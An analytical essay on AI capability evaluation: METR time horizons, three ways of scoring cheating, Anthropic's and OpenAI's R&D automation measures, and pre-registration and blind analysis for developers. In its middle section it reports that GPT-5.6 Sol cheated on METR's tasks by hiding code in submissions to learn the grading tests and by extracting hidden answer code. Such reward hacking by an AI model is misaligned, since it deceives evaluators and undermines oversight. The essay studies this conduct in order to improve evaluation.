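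A few tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and METR checked whether models did better on public tasks, which they might have seen in training. Leaving those tasks out changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but cut it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, almost entirely because of tasks from RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems that developers also use. On four RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5.

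METR had some reason to keep the tasks, although the result looks suspicious. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR concluded that the result probably just showed how much a few tasks can matter.

Random selections from the suite cannot show what the results would be for kinds of task it lacks. A later METR note by one of the 2025 paper's main authors reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison with real research tasks inside AI companies. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes for Google's. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and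 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap comes from the people METR uses for comparison. Its testers are skilled but new to each task, while a company's researchers already know their own projects and may finish the same work much faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also calls the sample of human testers very small and biased, and the tasks contrived. If the testers were too slow, every task would appear too long and every model too capable. METR thinks it probably overestimates how long an expert would take.

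Even the method of averaging testers' times affects the estimates. METR uses the geometric mean, so if two testers take 2 and 8 hours, it records 4 hours (the square root of 2 × 8). The ordinary average would be 5 hours. Across METR's data, the ordinary average would make recorded task lengths about 25% longer.

Choices like this one have much less effect on the trend, because making every task 25% longer would raise all models' horizons by the same proportion and leave the doubling time unchanged. When METR (2026) moved to its current, larger suite, the doubling time since 2019 remained 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. But a safety decision usually concerns one model, and the trend is little help in judging whether that model is an exception.

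### Three ways to score cheating

METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended much more on a single scoring rule than its result for Opus 4.6 had on any choice of analysis. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

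METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense because a model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it could work the answer out. This rule also keeps the result comparable with METR's figures for earlier models. But a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, so the rule can underestimate its ability. Counting refusals as failures can do the same.

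Discarding these attempts avoids guessing how the model would have done if it had followed the rules. This would work well if cheating were spread evenly across tasks. But here, discarding them left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, and the top of the resulting range is almost 900 times the bottom.

The argument for counting cheating as success is that finding and exploiting a flaw takes skill, and an attacker has no reason to follow the rules of a test. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it kept GPT-5.2-Codex's unintended pass in its Cyber Range results. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face break-in in July, so its tendency and ability to exploit flaws extended beyond METR's tasks. The argument is weaker for automated research, because a model can't solve an open scientific problem by stealing a hidden answer, as it may be able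 to on a test.

Small differences in success on long tasks can produce these large differences in the horizon. If GPT-5.6 Sol's curve had a slope of 0.6, a horizon of 11.3 hours would mean a 45% chance of success on a 16-hour task. A horizon of 71 hours would mean a 71% chance, and a horizon of 270 hours would mean an 84% chance. The highest of these success rates is not quite twice the lowest, but the corresponding horizon is 24 times as long, and most of its length is beyond that of any task in the suite.

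METR's standard rule gave the lowest and most reassuring figure because it counted every detected cheating attempt against the model, including on long tasks where a success would have raised the horizon a lot. METR was using this rule before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so it did not choose the rule to get a low result. But a rule fixed in advance can still be biased, and this one underestimates models more when they cheat more often on tasks they could have solved without cheating. If newer models cheat more, their measured progress could slow even while their abilities keep growing at the same rate.

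The rule also depends on detecting cheating. METR flags suspicious attempts using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them. If they miss a case of cheating, it counts as a success and raises the horizon, while an honest attempt wrongly flagged as cheating lowers it. METR added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol

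METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. They depended too heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, and the two higher figures were far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its suite's results unreliable. The lowest figure was under 16 hours, but its upper limit was 40 hours.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. It therefore believed that the model would not enable fully automated AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

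Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. A steady trend makes a sudden jump unlikely, but METR was testing the model partly to find out whether such a jump had happened. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which developed the model and had the right to approve METR's post. If OpenAI had tested the model weakly or scored it too strictly, METR could have underestimated the model's abilities as a result. METR's conclusion is still plausible, because a horizon of 270 hours would have been an extraordinary jump, but METR's own time-horizon tests could not establish that conclusion.

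### Reading several figures

At one doubling every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours represents about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard result, 11.3 hours, put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. A reader who saw only that result would probably conclude that the newer model was no better.

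Readers who have all the figures can check whether a decision depends on a disputed choice. Suppose a safety framework required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week. Every alternative estimate for Opus 4.6 is well below that level, so the method of analysis would not change the decision, though the uncertainty about tasks might. GPT-5.6 Sol is below the threshold if cheating counts as failure and above it under the other two rules. A developer that published only one of these figures could make the decision look much clearer than it was.

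Readers can also choose the scoring rule that fits their question. To judge whether the model can do honest research, they might start with the standard figure and treat it as a possible underestimate. If they are worried about hacking, they would want to know how often the model succeeded by any means. But METR did not state how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts it had flagged or on which tasks, so outsiders cannot calculate the result under their own rules.

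METR's main time-horizon page links to the analysis code and raw data, which makes this kind of recalculation easier. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted data he had left out of the fit better.

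Selective reporting is still possible even when METR publishes the alternatives. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind". It also skips some models because it has limited staff and time. Readers cannot tell whether the missing estimates would have been higher or lower than expected.

### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR has since widened its tests. Its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a test of conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026).

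In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on public models' ability to help with AI research. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

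Longer tasks should make it easier to find the upper limit of a model's ability. Open-ended tasks are also harder to cheat on in the way that spoiled the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement, because they have no hidden answer to copy. But they need human graders, so results such as the one on evaluation design depend on what METR's staff consider useful.

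## How developers measure AI's share of their own research

Tests such as METR's time horizons measure what a model can do on set tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such evidence in September 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported that it had built an "automated research intern".

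A developer that always wanted low estimates of dangerous capabilities would have had little reason to announce either result. Yet Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, so the company had not reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

The 26% comes from the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index by examining Slack messages and other internal work records. Anthropic had its own models rate how much of the work AI had done, on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI.

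| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Works with no human involvement | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% (calculated) |
| AL0 to AL2 | Does less, or nothing | Under 10% (calculated) |

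Anthropic could have used the same ratings to announce that AI takes a large part in over 90% of its research, that AI leads a quarter of it, or that AI does none of it alone. The cutoff between two levels can also make a gradual change look sudden. If a quarter of all tasks moved from just below the cutoff for "leads" to just above it, the index would rise by 25 points even though the work had hardly changed.

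Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Even a rater with no preference could inflate the reported share of work that Claude leads. Suppose Claude leads 20% of the work and collaborates on 70%, and the rater mistakes each level for the other one time in ten. The rater would wrongly count 7% of the work as led by Claude and 2% as collaborative, and so report that Claude leads 25%.

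The February figure limits how much of the rise such errors could explain. If Claude had already been collaborating on half of the work in February, the same rater would have reported at least 5%, but it reported under 1%. For rating errors to account for most of the rise, the rater would have to be applying a much looser standard than in February, or far more tasks would have to be close to the threshold.

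### From a share of work to a rate of progress

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the 26% figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the share of work AI does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up development. If Claude finished 26 of every 100 days' work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the company would need 74 days instead of 100, making it only 1.35 times as fast.

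An index of 26% is compatible with a company-wide speed-up of less or more than double, depending mostly on how much Claude speeds up the work it shares with people. Suppose that, out of 100 days' work, Claude does 26 days' work in a tenth of the time, has no effect on 10 days' work, and shares the remaining 64 with people. If it makes the shared work 1.2 times as fast, the company works about 1.5 times as fast. If it makes the shared work twice as fast, the company works about 2.2 times as fast.

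Faster work also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because experiments require computing power. If the pace of progress grew with the square root of research effort while computing power stayed the same, doubling the pace would take four times the effort. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report that its index had risen steeply and that the pace of progress had not doubled.

### Estimating the acceleration

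Anthropic estimates how fast its models are improving with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises a model's benchmark scores in one number. The company compares how fast its models' scores rose before and after a chosen date. This is a proxy, and someone still has to judge how much of any change in pace AI caused.

The estimates rose within a few weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the Opus 5.5 card and at about 1.7 times in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

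Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR got a higher figure than the Haiku card because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. METR warned that its baseline, growth from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.6. The assumed start date of the change can matter even more. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, it calculated a speed-up of 1.86 times if the change began with Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6.

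METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold requires only that progress double overall, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, so the figure to compare with 2 is 1.9 rather than 1.7.

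Treating METR's range as a probability distribution gives roughly a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. A developer could neither rule out nor prove a doubling on this evidence. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR wrote that benchmark scores suggested "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year", which would fit Anthropic's definition of a doubling.

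### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" while people direct it. Some of those tasks must be long enough to take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group, so if agents completed 60 of 100 tasks in that group, they completed fewer than 30 without help. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, since an intern works under direction. Agents needed more steering on more complex tasks, so they probably needed even more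 on tasks lasting a few days.

The classifier's results cover only tasks whose outcome it could determine, and researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. Both kinds of selection probably make agents look better at research than they are. But researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Naam's estimate of an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's research tasks is compatible with an AI intern that can work on a problem for days, if the intern often fails. If success rates fall with task length as METR found for Opus 4.6, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes implies a 50% horizon of about 2.7 hours and a 21% chance of success on a task that takes a person three working days. Whether such a system "can carry out" the work depends on the success rate a reader has in mind.

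Other figures in OpenAI's post could have supported very different headlines. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents accounted for 76% of all working time. Yet high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. The agents' running time includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and a researcher can raise it by starting several agents at once. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but noted that its computing power had grown significantly. It cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these measures.

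None of these measures assesses the quality of the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested quality by giving agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. An index of who did the work could still rate such projects as led by AI. Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail. The original authors may also be strict judges because they already have their own answers, but they can notice mistakes that a classifier would miss.

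### The choices behind the headlines

| Choice | Anthropic's automation index | Anthropic's acceleration estimate | OpenAI's research intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Work described in internal records | Points on an index of benchmark scores | Tasks that researchers gave to agents |
| What counts | Claude does most of a task while a person supervises | Progress at twice the earlier pace, with AI responsible for a substantial part | Agents can do well-defined tasks under human direction |
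| Rater | Anthropic's models | Benchmarks, then human judgement about the cause | An AI classifier |
| Baseline | The index in February 2026 | The pace in an earlier period | Success rates in January 2026 |
| Comparison with a company without AI | None | An estimate of how much of the change AI caused | None |

Only the acceleration estimate addresses what would have happened without AI, so it is the most relevant to Anthropic's threshold. It is also the hardest to make, because a company can count the tasks Claude led but has to infer how fast it would have moved without Claude.

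The companies could have reached the opposite headlines by choosing other proxies from their own data. Anthropic could have announced that AI had not doubled its pace, and OpenAI could have announced that its agents usually needed help with a day's work. In its safety assessment, Anthropic could have emphasised the jump from under 1% to 26%.

### Reasons to want a high figure

In 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026. It defined the term itself, made the measurements, and announced on 6 September that it had met the goal. Because the deadline was public, OpenAI stood to benefit from a definition that was easy to meet.

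Anthropic had political and financial reasons to prefer a high figure. It published its index five days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid automation made his argument more urgent. It was also preparing what could be the largest share offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The best outside evidence suggests that Anthropic's estimates were too low, at least for how much its work was speeding up. METR read the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's own estimate was also higher than those in Anthropic's recent system cards, though METR had newer data.

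Anthropic may have been cautious for a reason unrelated to safety thresholds. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Even a company that wants to impress investors may understate its progress in public to keep its methods from rivals.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates than METR did. In informal Slack polls, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had raised similar objections to Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6.

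A developer whose estimates were biased by its interests would understate a capability in its safety reports and overstate it in its announcements. METR's finding on the risk report fits the understatement, but nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of the 26% figure, so there is no comparable evidence of overstatement.

### What an outside check would need

To check the automation index, outsiders would need a random sample of the work records from both February and August. People who had not seen the models' ratings could rate the same work, which would show whether the models' ratings were too high and whether the rating standard had changed between the two months. To check OpenAI's claim, outsiders would also need the failed and uncertain tasks and a record of how much each intervention contributed.

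AI's effect on research speed is harder to measure. A company could randomly assign some projects to work without AI, but when METR tried to repeat its developer trial, many people refused to do so. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes tracking several indirect measures, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Accountants could check this share without an AI rater, but it would also rise if a company bought more computing power to train larger models.

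Selective reporting would be harder if all developers used the same measure. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, and published OpenAI's own results. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomed the disclosure but objected that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and varies with a developer's data and method of dividing text. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Because this baseline is so flat, almost any later improvement would look like a dramatic acceleration.

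Unless readers can also see the evidence, they have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. METR had unusually broad access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety framework.

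## Fixing choices in advance and disclosing them

A developer can reduce bias in its own estimates by making its choices before it sees the results and disclosing any it makes afterwards. Several practices do this, and each prevents a different bias, so a developer that adopts only one is still exposed to the others.

### Setting the test in advance

Advance specification means writing down the test, the cut-off and the scoring rules before running the test. This prevents a developer from choosing, deliberately or not, rules that suit the result. Outsiders can check when the rules were written only if the developer publishes them or gives a copy to someone else.

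Some evidence that fixing choices in advance changes results comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. The researchers who published from 2000 onwards had registered their trials on a public website, where they had to declare their main outcome in advance. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication.

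| Result for the main outcome | Published before 2000, not registered in advance | Published from 2000, registered in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit for some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that did succeed. That is almost the same share as before 2000. But this comparison only shows what researchers could have done without registration, and the earlier researchers may not have done it.

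Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of earlier ones. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would tend to produce more positive results. They also doubted that a shortage of good new drugs was the cause, because nearly all the treatments had been studied before. They took better ordinary care more seriously, because it leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials.

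The data cannot separate these explanations, because all the later trials were registered in advance and none of the earlier ones were. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. Deaths offer a rough check, since researchers have little freedom in how they count them. Five of the earlier trials found a significant reduction in deaths, compared with at most one of the later ones. That fall was not statistically significant, but flexible reporting would not easily explain it. Null results are also common in very large trials outside this group, and *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports a significant benefit for the main outcome in 33 of 120. Registration probably explains part of the drop in positive results among heart trials, but nobody knows how much.

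Developers testing for a dangerous capability often hope to find nothing, so specifying their choices in advance should make their results more alarming. Registration in medicine should have the opposite effect, making results less impressive, because medical researchers usually hope to find an effect.

### Hiding the answer

A team can't foresee every problem, and some choices have to wait until it has the data. Blind analysis lets the team make those choices while the answer is still hidden. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early case from the 1930s. The physicist F. G. Dunnington was measuring a property of the electron, and his result depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to pick an angle near 340 degrees and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish.

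Physicists searching for a very rare event usually know where in the data it would appear. They hide that region while they decide which events to keep and estimate how many false ones to expect. This stops them from adjusting the rules to remove a few unwanted events or to strengthen a faint signal.

For precise measurements, they hide the answer itself. An experiment called KTeV, which measured a very small quantity, had its software display

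hidden value = s × measured value + C

where C was a secret random number and s was secretly either 1 or −1. Suppose the measured value was 0.002, s was −1 and C was 0.7. The screen would show 0.698. If a new rule for selecting data raised the measured value to 0.0025, the screen would show 0.6975. The physicists could see that the rule mattered, but not whether it had moved the result toward the one they expected. KTeV revealed the real value to its own team a week before announcing it.

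The team also has to accept the result. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), an analysis is fully blind only if the physicists agree beforehand not to change any step after seeing the result.

Physicists disagree about how much they need blind analysis. Roodman points to a set of particle lifetime measurements that agreed so closely that chance alone would produce less agreement 98.5% of the time. This could happen if teams stopped looking for mistakes once their results matched earlier work. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues instead that large shifts in accepted values coincided with better measuring techniques and so are not evidence of bias, and that blinding makes it harder to find errors or notice something unexpected. Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*,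 says that physicists use the method inconsistently and often do not explain how strictly they applied it. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who want other sciences to adopt blind analysis, say that researchers should test how well it works.

An AI developer could use a version of blinding when testing for dangerous capabilities. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, which recommends blinding for psychology, notes that it takes at least two parties, a data manager who hides the results and an analyst who designs the analysis. The data manager could mix the new model's attempts with those of older models and replace the models' names with codes. The analyst would then decide which attempts to exclude, and how to score half-finished ones, without knowing which model would benefit. This would work less well if the new model had a recognisable style or was obviously better than the others.

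### Choices made after the results

When several analyses are defensible, a developer can report all of them, as METR did for Claude Opus 4.6. In the earlier invented example of 100 simulated break-ins, making or skipping each of the five adjustments gives 32 possible scores, from 26.6 to 60, and 16 of them are above the cut-off of 40. A reader who saw only the final score of 26.6 would think the model was well below the cut-off.

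Someone still has to decide which analyses are defensible, and a developer could fill the list with lenient ones. In their study of referees, Silberzahn and colleagues dealt with this by sending the 29 teams' methods to other teams for criticism without revealing the results. In a comment published alongside MacCoun and Perlmutter's, Silberzahn and Uhlmann warned that using many teams takes a lot of resources and does not remove every bias, since someone must still choose the question and the data.

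Symmetric checking means examining a welcome result as closely as an unwelcome one. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* calls it a methodological mistake to stop looking for bugs as soon as a result agrees with accepted theory. In the earlier calculation, a developer that repeated a test only after a high score cleared a borderline model 75% of the time. If it repeated every test and used the second result, it would clear the model 50% of the time. Repeating a random selection of tests also gives 50%, with fewer runs, provided the developer selects them before seeing the scores.

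An adjustment log records every change the developer makes after the first score, with the reason, size and direction of each. It makes a pattern of biased choices visible, though it does not prevent them. In the break-in example, a log would show that all five adjustments lowered the score. The log should also include adjustments that the team considered and rejected. Otherwise a team could keep the score low by rejecting every change that would raise it, and the log would not show this.

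### Three proposals for AI developers

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests. A developer would have to explain why it believes that it has considered all the relevant threats, that its proxy tasks are valid, and that it has elicited the model's full ability. If it also made claims about future models, it would have to explain why it expects warning signs to appear long enough before the danger. Outside experts would review these justifications, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate.

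This proposal goes well beyond disclosure. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially for AI systems acting on their own, which might find ways to cause harm that no human had considered. A strict regulator would therefore have grounds to stop some development now. Critics could object that such a rule treats the lack of a good test as evidence of danger. Nobody seems to have measured how far developers follow the proposal.

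*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 28-criterion standard for reporting automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the elicitation methods, the results under other test conditions, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among those staff. Under the standard, developers should state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, whether they decided this before the test, and what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion.

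*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports before the standard existed. The standard has 23 criteria if alternatives, such as human and automated grading, are counted as one. At least one report fully met eight of these criteria, and at least one partly met another eight, which none fully met. No report met the other seven. None of the three companies gave an example question or specified concretely what evidence would have reversed its conclusion.

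The reports did worse on individual tests, because each company disclosed different things about different tests. For any one test, Anthropic's report at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google DeepMind's no more than 5 of 19. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

Some omissions affected how readers would interpret the scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking one correct answer. When the test's designers used a harder format that required identifying every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI disclosed the format it used but not how it might affect the result, and the designers published their recommended format only after OpenAI's report.

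These figures should be treated with some caution. All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledged that others might score the reports differently, though they gave the companies a chance to object. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most, and it seemed to them that reports had become more detailed over time. STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test.

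*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to test each model both with and without its safeguards. Developers need the test without safeguards because refusals can hide what the model can do, and they need the test with safeguards to learn whether those safeguards work.

A survey of six companies in early 2025 found that OpenAI had published detailed results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested versions of its models that rarely refused, but had not reported results with safeguards. Google had reported only results with safeguards. Meta's account was too vague to classify, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had given no details of either kind of result.

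Bowen and colleagues then tested four models on chemistry knowledge that could be misused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous requests, while o1 complied with about four to six (10% to 15%). The two models had similar abilities but very different safeguards, which neither test would have shown alone. Whether the models counted as having dangerous knowledge still depended on the cut-off, since both would at 60% and neither would at 80%.

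### A one-page disclosure

In a hypothetical example, a developer combines these practices to test whether its new model can break into a small company's network without human help.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Proxy | 40 simulated break-ins, with no human defenders |
| Cut-off | The developer will treat the capability as present if the model solves 50% of the tasks or more |
| Date set | 2 March, with a copy sent to an outside reviewer; testing began on 13 April |
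| Model and attempts | A version that does not refuse; ten attempts per task, and one success counts as solving it |
| First score | 21 of 40 (52.5%) |
| Exclusions | Two tasks with faulty servers, neither of them solved, under a rule set on 2 March. **Raises** the score to 21 of 38 (55.3%) |
| Adjustments after the results | Three tasks that the model solved only through a flaw in the simulation now count as failures. **Lowers** the score to 18 of 38 (47.4%) |
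| Adjustments considered and rejected | Remove those three tasks from the total instead. Would give 18 of 35 (51.4%) |
| Checks | Staff read the records of every task, solved or not, and found no other errors |
| Verdict | Below the cut-off |
| What would reverse the verdict | One more solved task, or either of the other two ways to treat the flaw |

A developer that published only the final score and the cut-off would accurately report that the model scored 47.4% on a test where 50% indicates danger. The full page also shows that the model passed the cut-off under the rules the developer had set in advance, and that the verdict depends on one decision the developer made after it knew the score. That decision may still be right, because real networks would not have that flaw. But the developer would have to defend it, and the fact that the model found the flaw is a reason for concern.

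### Objections and replies

Disclosure can help attackers. A detailed biology question may reveal which steps matter most, and a full account of elicitation may teach people how to get around safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer withhold such details if it gave them to an independent body, which would then vouch for them in the report. Bowen and colleagues similarly suggest that developers send the full results to a government institute, which would publish a summary. The page above would not help an attacker, since the cut-off, the number of attempts and the direction of each adjustment are not hazardous.

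At a minimum, Bowen and colleagues would accept a public statement of whether the model crossed each threshold, without the score. That protects sensitive information but hides how close the result was, so readers could not tell a model that scored 47.4% from one that scored 5%.

Trade secrets raise a similar problem, because a company's elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest the same remedy, with an outside body confirming that the developer followed good practice. The developer gives up little this way, but readers can't check the evidence themselves, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. The developer also decides what counts as secret, except where the law requires disclosure.

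A more practical objection is that tests go out of date. A developer may register a test in March and learn by June that its new model answers every question, or that users have found a much better way to prompt the model. Holding the developer to the old plan would then make its estimates worse. McCaslin and colleagues therefore allow developers to change their interpretation after registering it, as long as they disclose the change. Reed and colleagues also prefer indicative thresholds to binding ones.

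The developer can limit the harm from such changes by reporting the result under both the old rule and the new one. For instance, if Anthropic had done this when it lowered its limit for critical failures in virology protocols, readers could have seen whether the change affected later verdicts. Some physicists settle a new method on a small sample of their data, then apply it to the rest and leave the sample out of the final result. A developer could likewise set its scoring rules using older models or a few practice tasks, then leave those tasks out of the new model's score.

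A developer who must set a threshold in advance may set it too high, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Fixing the threshold prevents the developer from moving it later, but does not correct one that is too lenient. It can also make the result look more rigorous than it is. Anthropic fixed its fivefold limit for the Claude Opus 4 trial in advance, but this did not help because the limit was impossible to reach.

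Developers can respond to this bias by publishing the threshold and their reasons for it before the test, when nobody knows whom it will favour. An outsider who knew how people usually score without the model could then have pointed out that Anthropic's limit was out of reach. Comparing the threshold with human performance also helps. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's six chemistry and biology quizzes, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly level with them on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology quiz. A developer would have struggled to defend a threshold far above the human scores without explaining why expert-level answers were still safe.

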